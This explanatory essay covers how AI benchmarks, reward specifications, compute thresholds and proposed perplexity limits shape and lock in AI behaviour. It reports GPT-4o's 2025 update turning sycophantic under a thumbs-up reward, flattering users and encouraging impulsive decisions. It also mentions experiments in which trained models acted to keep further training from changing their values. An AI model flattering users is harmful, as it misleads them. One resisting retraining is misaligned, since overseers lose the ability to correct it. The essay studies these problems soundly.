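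This reduces one obstacle to switching benchmarks, the loss of a long series. A new benchmark can join the scale once enough models have been tested on both it and some older ones. The method works less well if each developer reports different tests, as most of the benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' data suggest they do. Epoch AI partly avoids this by testing many models itself. Scores on very new benchmarks are still a weak guide, because most models do badly on them and the method probably overestimates the benchmarks' difficulty.

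The common scale could itself become hard to revise, because each new use gives someone a reason to keep it as it is. Ho and colleagues already use it to forecast capabilities, estimate how quickly training methods improve and look for sudden accelerations in progress. They acknowledge that it probably favours mathematics and reasoning, and that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. Claude models, for example, did better on SWE-bench Verified than the scale predicted, but worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

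The formula makes it hard for a very different kind of test to affect the result. Suppose someone adds a benchmark of how honestly models admit their mistakes, and its scores are unrelated to performance on the other tests. The best-fitting slope would be close to zero, so the benchmark would barely change any model's estimated capability. New tests can therefore easily replace old ones that measure much the same thing, but an index user who cares about honesty would need a separate number.

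Retired benchmarks can also still affect the scale. Ho and colleagues' data included SWE-bench Verified, and they warn that errors in the underlying tests carry over into the scale. Anyone who recalculates it can leave out a faulty benchmark or give it less weight, if enough other tests still connect the older models to the newer ones.

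## Reward specifications for AI systems

A reward specification is everything that determines which outputs score higher in training: the instructions to human raters, their ratings, the models that predict those ratings, and automatic graders. It helps shape the model, whereas a benchmark scores the model after training and can be dropped without changing it. Developers can change any part of a reward specification quickly, but past choices are harder to undo because a trained model keeps the behaviors that earned rewards, developers may train later models on its outputs, and users come to rely on how it behaves.

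### How ratings become a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines a typical training sequence. The developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. The model then writes answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Many of the scores are based on the preferences of raters, who see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one.

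People can't rate every answer that a model writes during training, so the developer fits a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and produces a number. If answers A and B get the rewards *a* and *b*, the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It has the same S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use to put AI benchmarks on one scale.

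Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. Answer A praises the plan and answer B explains its flaws. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, its reward should be 1 higher than B's, because 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is 0.73. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 5 and 4 fit as well as 1 and 0.

An untrained reward model might start by scoring the praise 0.2 and the criticism 0.6, which implies a 40% chance that a rater picks the praise. If the rater picks it, the penalty is −ln(0.40), or about 0.9. The penalty would have been about 0.3 if the model had predicted 73%. The training program adjusts the reward model to lower the total penalty over many thousands of comparisons.

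The reward model gives each answer a single score, with no separate score for the 27 raters who wanted criticism. It also applies what it has learned to prompts that no rater has seen, so a mild preference for praise in one set of comparisons can raise the reward for praise in general.

### Training against the reward

A model trained only to get high rewards may find strange answers that the reward model overrates, which is a case of Goodhart's law. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

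objective = average reward − β × drift

Drift is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the new model gives, and β sets how much it counts. If there are only two possible answers and training works perfectly, the outcome is:

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^((*a* − *b*)/β)

Suppose the starting model praises the business plan 20% of the time, so the odds of praise are 0.25, and the reward for praise is higher by 1:

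| β | Chance of praise after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

When the penalty is weak, almost every user gets the answer that 73% of raters preferred. The developer's choice of β can therefore matter as much as the raters' opinions.

Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the main model directly to fit the comparisons. This method, direct preference optimisation, is based on the same two formulas.

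### Automatic graders and written principles

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers automate much of the scoring. A program can check a mathematics answer against the known solution, or run tests on code. Flattery doesn't affect these graders, but they can have the same faults as coding benchmarks, whose tests sometimes reject correct work.

A language model can grade essays or personal advice. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers using a list of written principles, and its choices replace some human ratings. Another technique, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about the text of the rules before it answers.

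By 2026 developers were combining these methods. OpenAI had already described using several reward signals at once, for correctness, helpfulness, safety, popularity with users and agreement with its written policy. A developer that does this has to decide how much weight to give each signal, much as a social media platform weights likes and comments. OpenAI still used reinforcement learning (training on rewards), example answers and preference data, according to *Where the goblins came from* (2026). *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), also from OpenAI, adds that deliberative alignment helps but is not a complete solution.

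### A policy that is easy to rewrite

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public written policy on how its models should behave. The company published it in 2024 and has revised it often. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update also dropped most of the rules on style.

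This was a partial redefinition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the absolute prohibitions were unchanged between the two versions and that the ranking of whose instructions take priority was basically the same. But OpenAI had moved a rule about controlling side effects to a level that users can override, and had cut back sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz considers the new document similar to the old one overall, but objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

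OpenAI can revise the text without anyone else's consent. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The text leaves out most details of how training works, so that OpenAI can change the policy and the training method separately.

For the same reason, a new policy doesn't change a model until OpenAI trains the model to follow it. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead. In March 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the document, and Constantin reports that it said so again in October. Training can lag behind the text, teach something that contradicts it, or miss situations that come up only in real use.

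Such policies could become harder to change once people outside the companies use them. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers around the world have begun to publish their own. A public policy lets users tell whether surprising behaviour is a mistake or intended, but only if it stays the same long enough for them to learn it. OpenAI wants the Spec to be revisable "without turning into an unstable moving target."

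### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the rewards for GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version, released on 24 and 25 April, turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI thinks that several changes that had each looked helpful together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores the frank answer about the business plan 0.6 above the flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.0 above the frank one. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs signal 0.1, the frank answer leads by 0.44, but if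 the weights are equal, it trails by 0.20.

The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy throughout. A sentence in the policy had little effect while part of the reward favoured the opposite behaviour.

OpenAI's checks before launch also failed. The update did well on automatic tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial counted thumbs-up clicks among its measures, so it partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to earn. A platform has a similar problem when it ranks posts by engagement and then tests the ranking by engagement.

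OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company still had the old weights (the numbers set by training), so it didn't need to retrain anything. The update was only four days old, so few people could have come to depend on it. Users didn't have to do anything, whereas every lender has to adapt its own systems to a new credit score.

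OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat personality problems as grounds for delay. It also conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.

### What later models inherit

Restoring an old version works only if someone notices the fault in time. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The company had been training its models for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and the reward for that personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem.

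Responses written under the Nerdy instructions made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. During training, however, mentions rose by almost the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI also found many goblin mentions in the example answers it used to train GPT-5.5, because some of those answers came from earlier models.

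Under the formula for drift, a small bias can build up over successive models. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, the grader gives such answers an extra 0.1, and β is also 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a goblin by e, or about 2.7. If each new model starts from the previous one's behaviour and trains with the same grader, the rate rises to 2.7 answers in 1,000, then 7.3, then about 20. Removing the extra reward at that point would stop the growth but leave the rate at about 20 in 1,000, because the drift penalty would keep the next model close to the previous one's behaviour.

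OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy setting, it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of reused answers from the effect of the way the model generalised its rewards.

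Filtering out words may not be enough for other traits. In *subliminal learning*, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model through unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method of Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect. For example, they instruct a teacher to be obsessed with cats and have it write number sequences. There are no references to cats in the sequences, but a student trained on them sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and smaller models from Alibaba and Google. Students often pick up related traits too, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).

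It is unclear how much this matters outside the laboratory. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally did not occur when teacher and student came from different base models, which would limit its spread between companies but not between versions of one company's model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that saves computing resources by adjusting only a small set of added weights. If that is right, full retraining would carry less risk. OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its customer training service, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the results for GPT-4o.

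### When OpenAI retired GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Most users lost access to GPT-4o at the same time. Protests spread under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work. These users had learned its quirks and built routines around its answers, so they faced ordinary switching costs. About 27% described being attached to it as a companion, and one student complained that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend."

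Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 2% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about switching to an alternative.

Neither study can show how common these feelings were, because people who use a protest hashtag are not typical users. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270. Wu also used an AI model to classify the posts, which may have introduced errors.

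OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Users objected again, partly because they found its successor cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This time the company did not reverse its decision, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). That could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also understates how many liked the model, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and few users change a default, as Meta found when it let people hide like counts.

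The protests thus delayed the retirement by six months. Unlike holders of index-linked bonds, the users had no contract or law that could stop it, but they did influence the next models, which were now judged partly by the old model's character. OpenAI said that the users' feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which got more personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

This complicates using approval as a reward. The warmth that people missed may have helped them, but it is hard to separate from the agreeableness OpenAI had been trying to reduce. Using a model for a long time can also change what people want from the next one.

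Software that relies on GPT-4o had more time. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model remained available to developers, who pay to connect their own programs to it. But Wu notes that four days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI also withdrew the developer version closest to the one ChatGPT had used. The newest fixed version that developers could still use dated from November 2024.

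### The argument for permanent lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make it possible to preserve a set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They do not claim that this is likely.

The argument starts from the fact that computers can copy information without loss. Suppose someone stores three copies of a file, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong before the next check. If a program corrects each bit by majority vote, the chance of an error in a given bit falls to about three in a trillion, and more copies reduce it further.

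A written constitution can survive for centuries, but people have to interpret it, and each generation reads it differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that AI systems as capable as people run an institution and hold its founding values. Such systems need not age or retire. If one system's values began to drift, the institution could compare it with a stored original and reset it. In a new situation, the institution could restart the original and ask it what to do.

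The institution would also need protection from rivals, so the argument for the longest periods assumes that most of the world's economic and military power either supports the institution or can't resist it.

Current AI systems fall well short of these conditions. OpenAI did not intend its models to keep mentioning goblins and struggled to stop them, so developers can't yet choose exactly which traits a model keeps. But most of that drift came from training new models, and an institution that wanted to preserve its values could avoid retraining. The assumption about power is harder to satisfy because several companies and countries now compete to build the best models, and each would have reason to oppose an arrangement that fixed someone else's values.

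In experiments, some trained models have acted to prevent further training from changing their values. Developers are trying to train models to accept such changes instead. For instance, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's new Model Spec requires the company's models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown.

### Feedback between models and beliefs

Beliefs could also become fixed without anyone planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a loop in which AI models learn opinions from people, repeat them to people and then learn from the results.

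In their mathematical model, one AI system and a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes observations, hears the AI's estimate and combines the two. The AI bases its estimate on what the people believe, but they mistakenly treat that estimate as independent evidence.

With *N* participants in total, let *x* be the weight the AI gives each person's belief and *y* the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if:

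(*N* − 1) × *x* × *y* > 1

Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.12. If each person holds one unit of confidence, the AI receives 100 × 0.12 = 12 units, and each person gets back 12 × 0.12 = 1.44. Confidence grows by 44% on every pass through the loop without any new evidence, and early errors soon outweigh anything people observe later. If both weights are 0.08, each person gets back only 0.64 units, so the recycled confidence shrinks on every pass and the group finds the truth.

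Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, because with 100 people each weight needs to be only slightly above 0.1. But this depends on the AI adding up everyone's confidence. If it instead treated the 100 people together as one source as reliable as itself, it would give each person a weight of 0.01. The group would then go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

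They also ran simulations in which 100 AI agents, standing in for people, repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that could see all their opinions. On each of four controversial topics, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme. However, the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, and people may be less willing to change their minds.

The study's evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with OpenAI's models over about a year. The study measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward after each of three switches to a newer version, as would be expected from the feedback loop. A separate analysis that followed the most active users individually found declines on all six measures of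 variety, but only two were statistically significant.

These findings only weakly support lock-in. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call for randomised trials. Users who raise fewer kinds of topics haven't necessarily adopted the same beliefs, let alone beliefs that new evidence couldn't change. Fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions also counteract the loop.

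### Whether AI also makes revision cheaper

AI can do much of the work of changing an old system, so such changes may not stay as expensive as predictions of lock-in often assume. If a developer wanted to relabel a million comparisons under a new policy, people would need 50,000 hours at three minutes each, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. Many copies of an AI grader could do it much faster. AI can also rewrite the old software that helps make a credit score or an interest rate hard to replace. OpenAI has already used AI to diagnose a faulty reward. Codex compared training answers that mentioned goblins with answers that didn't, which led the company to the Nerdy signal.

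A grader may pass on its own biases, however. If an old model relabels the data for a new one, the new labels may reproduce the preferences that the developer wanted to change. People would still have to check a sample of the labels and know what to look for. OpenAI's testers missed sycophancy partly because they focused more on changes in tone and style.

Cheaper labour removes only some of the obstacles. It would have helped people who had built work routines around GPT-4o, but not those who wanted the same companion back. It also gives bondholders no reason to accept lower payments.

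The objection is therefore strongest against accidental lock-in, where people want to change a system but can't afford to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are concerned with cases where the people or systems in control don't want a change. Cheap retraining would not help anyone outside that group, and the group could use it to correct any system that had begun to drift from the original values.

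## Compute thresholds and perplexity limits in AI rules

OpenAI could undo a bad change to its rewards within days because nobody outside the company had to agree. Governments have now written another AI metric, training compute, into law, where only a legislature or an authorised agency can change it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The first European duties tied to a compute threshold began in August 2025. Limits on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, are still only a proposal. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in November 2026 that developers agree to them.

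### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable models have to identify them, preferably before release. Test scores are available only after training, and people often dispute what the tests measure. But a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take in advance, because it has to reserve the chips.

A common estimate multiplies three numbers:

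operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. An inspector could check this figure against the hardware. Running at 40% of capacity, 30,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second would take 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, to do the same work.

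California's law explicitly favors such a measure. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, officials who propose a new definition must consider whether developers can tell in advance that it covers them, whether it is simple to apply and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute meets all three criteria better than any test of what a model can do. The definition should also reflect technological developments, and compute does worse on this criterion because it is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

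### The thresholds and who can change them

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

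California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of such models must publish a basic transparency report. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish fuller reports and a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold.

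The 10^26 figure predates both state laws. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order as the threshold until the Commerce Department set its own. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California enacted the same number that September.

| Law | Threshold | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission | A delegated act, which the European Parliament or member governments can block |
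| California SB 53 | 10^26 | State legislature | A new statute, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | State legislature | A new statute |

The European procedure for changing the threshold is the lightest. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust it. Once the Commission adopts a change, Parliament and the governments have three months to object, which they can extend by another three.

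California's Department of Technology must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires a report every year after that, with no end date. But the department can only advise. A California State Assembly analysis describes its role as guiding the legislature on which companies the law should cover.

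An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation each year, also starting by 1 January 2027, according to the California Legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 kept the yearly review but left the decision with elected legislators, which makes changes slower but gives companies more warning of them.

The department must also take account of thresholds elsewhere, and match any federal definition that fits the law's purpose. Companies that operate in several states would rather have one definition than three, but an outdated number could last longer if every government waits for the others to act. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues,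 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that California's early choices, including which companies to cover, will shape the state's approach for years. It also warns that governments that act too soon may entrench ineffective policies.

In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended mandatory independent testing and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators attach these powers to the existing definition of a frontier developer, companies near the threshold will have much more to gain or lose from changing that definition than they do under a law that mainly requires reports.

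### Expectations that the threshold would cover too much

When California passed SB 53, the usual worry was that its threshold would gradually cover too many companies. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of "scope creep" as computing became cheaper and investment grew. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26.

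There were already signs that capable models could stay below the threshold. In early 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10^26 model, though the company added that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan added that public estimates of these models' training compute had typically been too high. Forecasts of how many models will cross each threshold rely on such estimates, so they may be too high as well. The errors also weaken one of the main arguments for using compute as the metric, which is that outsiders can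 verify it, because they can do so only if they can see the hardware logs.

SB 53 covers Anthropic as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the compute threshold. But the law requires transparency reports only for new frontier models. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a less willing company could release a powerful model that falls below the threshold without a report.

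### How a fixed threshold drifts

Training methods improve, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of capability. Ho and colleagues, who put AI benchmarks on a common scale, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. Suppose that in January 2026 a developer needed exactly 10^26 operations to build a model that lawmakers considered worth regulating. The table shows how many it would need later for an equally capable model:

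| | Efficiency improves threefold a year | Efficiency improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| January 2027 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| January 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| January 2029 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the faster rate, such a model would fall below even the EU's threshold after about 15 months. California's procedure is slow by comparison. If the Department of Technology recommends a change on 1 January 2027 and legislators pass it that year, the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. By then the threshold would have to be 36 times lower to cover the same capability.

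Lawmakers may not want to cover the same level of capability forever, because a model that was dangerous in 2026 may be ordinary, and well defended against, by 2028. SB 53 is meant to cover frontier models, and developers can advance the frontier both by using more compute and by using it better. A compute threshold therefore creates errors in both directions. A company with poor methods that uses 2 × 10^25 operations today and triples its compute every year will cross 10^26 in about 18 months, while a rival with much better methods could have a stronger model and stay under the threshold. So Orrick's worry and Kaplan's disclosure can both be right.

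Reinforcement learning has also changed how much capability developers get from a given amount of training compute. In pretraining, a model learns from every token it tries to predict. In reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, a model may have to generate thousands or even millions of tokens to learn a single bit of information, whether its answer was right, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Yet capabilities improved faster when developers began to rely on it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index started to grow 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when models that reason at length before answering appeared. California's definition includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, so developers can't avoid counting compute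 by moving it there. But two models with the same total can now differ greatly in ability, depending on how their developers divided it between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which a training threshold doesn't count.

Compute thresholds can also miss models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" on the teacher's answers. If the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations and the student 2 × 10^25, the student may keep much of the teacher's ability with a fifteenth of the compute. California's total includes later changes to a model, but a student is a new model, and the definition doesn't mention the teacher's training. The EU's total includes the compute for generating synthetic training data, which would cover running the teacher but not training it. The gap matters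 most when the student belongs to a different company, which may never have trained a model above the threshold.

### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how much computation went into training it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", then does the same for every other token. The average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss.

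Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the correct tokens in a three-token text. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. Perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki argued that methods aimed at specific skills mostly draw on the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured before reinforcement learning. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase and was kept out of training. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

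He then proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until people had made a specified advance in understanding and monitoring AI, and further limits would follow. His example of an advance was a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Each limit would be a floor, because lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 50%. He did not say what these capabilities would be.

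OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that AI companies had agreed under a White House accord to set common safety standards, and that Altman suggested talks about perplexity could help.

### Comparing companies that split text differently

Perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens in different ways. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers Anthropic's perplexity figures.

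In this invented example, two models assign exactly the same probability to a passage of 400 characters, so the negative logarithms add up to 70 for both:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 100 | 130 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Loss per character | 0.175 | 0.175 |

A limit of 0.68 per token would force Developer B to stop but let Developer A continue with an equally good model. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the difference. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment wasn't hard. Davidmanheim answered that a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why a rule needs adjusting.

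Even OpenAI's own series may not be fully consistent. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the series doesn't correct for the new way of splitting text that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. The sample of test text was also small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

The choice of test text matters as much. A model trained on a lot of code will do well on a codebase but may do no better than other models on novels. Other companies also can't run the test unless OpenAI shares its private code. A neutral organisation could instead hold one secret text for testing every company's models, as some benchmark makers keep their questions private.

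### A sudden acceleration, or a company catching up

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the OpenAI data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A drop of 0.05 would take more than two years at the old rate and less than four months at the new one. METR has since estimated that the new rate is four to ten times the old one, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

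gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then released the accumulated improvements at once. The bend in the curve coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as the result of two years of research. Mowshowitz's reading of the graph fits this account, since the scores barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later.

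Anthropic's data partly support gw. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December. Anthropic and OpenAI used different test texts, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. METR found that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speedup was less clear than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of this difference to OpenAI's flat period, during which Anthropic's loss kept falling. Catching up therefore seems to explain some of OpenAI's acceleration, though probably not all of it. This makes it hard for anyone setting a limit to predict when developers will reach it, because the fall in perplexity should slow if OpenAI has used up its backlog of improvements.

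### What a loss limit would leave out

The two main indices of AI capability, Epoch AI's and one of METR's own, show no similar acceleration in early 2026. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers proposed a possible reason on 5 December: models differ in how well they use extra tokens to reason before answering, and using them well can raise benchmark scores even when the underlying perplexity barely changes.

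Kaplan made a related criticism of Pachocki's proposal. He considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but it does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, yet they score 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a large gap given that only two points separated the top two models in June 2026. A limit based on loss alone would have treated both models the same.

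Loss and compute therefore have different blind spots:

| What the developer does | Training compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Makes pretraining more efficient | Stays the same or falls | Falls |
| Adds reinforcement learning | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Lets the model reason for longer when it answers | Stays the same | Stays the same |

A regulator tracking both numbers would notice the first two changes but not the third. Pachocki had anticipated part of the criticism, listing advances outside pretraining among the problems with his proposal, along with comparisons between companies, the lack of a link to tests of specific dangers, and uncertainty about how low perplexity can go. He also wanted the limits to include "other measurements", but the more weight those carry, the more the rule loses the simplicity of a single number.

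### Whether a first limit could be improved later

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the proposal but prefers other ways to slow AI development. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version in which companies agree, for at least a few months, not to train models with lower perplexity. They worry that later training may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

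Larsen and colleagues also warn of an "overhang". If a limit stops companies from training better models but not from discovering better methods, unused methods accumulate. Suppose OpenAI stays at a log-perplexity of 0.70 for six months while its researchers find improvements at the recent rate. When the limit ends, its next model's log-perplexity could drop by 0.078 at once. Thieves could also steal the unused methods and give them to a competitor that never accepted the limit. Larsen and colleagues still think a temporary delay is usually worthwhile, and they would add a limit on research into better pretraining methods.

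Developers could also game perplexity. Larsen and colleagues note that a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A developer could do this more subtly by choosing a symbol that users can do without, and that makes up one token in 1,000, and training its model to give that symbol a probability of 10^−50. Each appearance would add about 115 to the total, which raises the average by 0.115. At the recent rate of progress, this would hide about nine months of improvement while leaving the model almost as useful. An auditor could catch this by looking at individual tokens, but it would be harder to judge a company that had changed its training objective for good reasons and raised its model's perplexity as a side effect.

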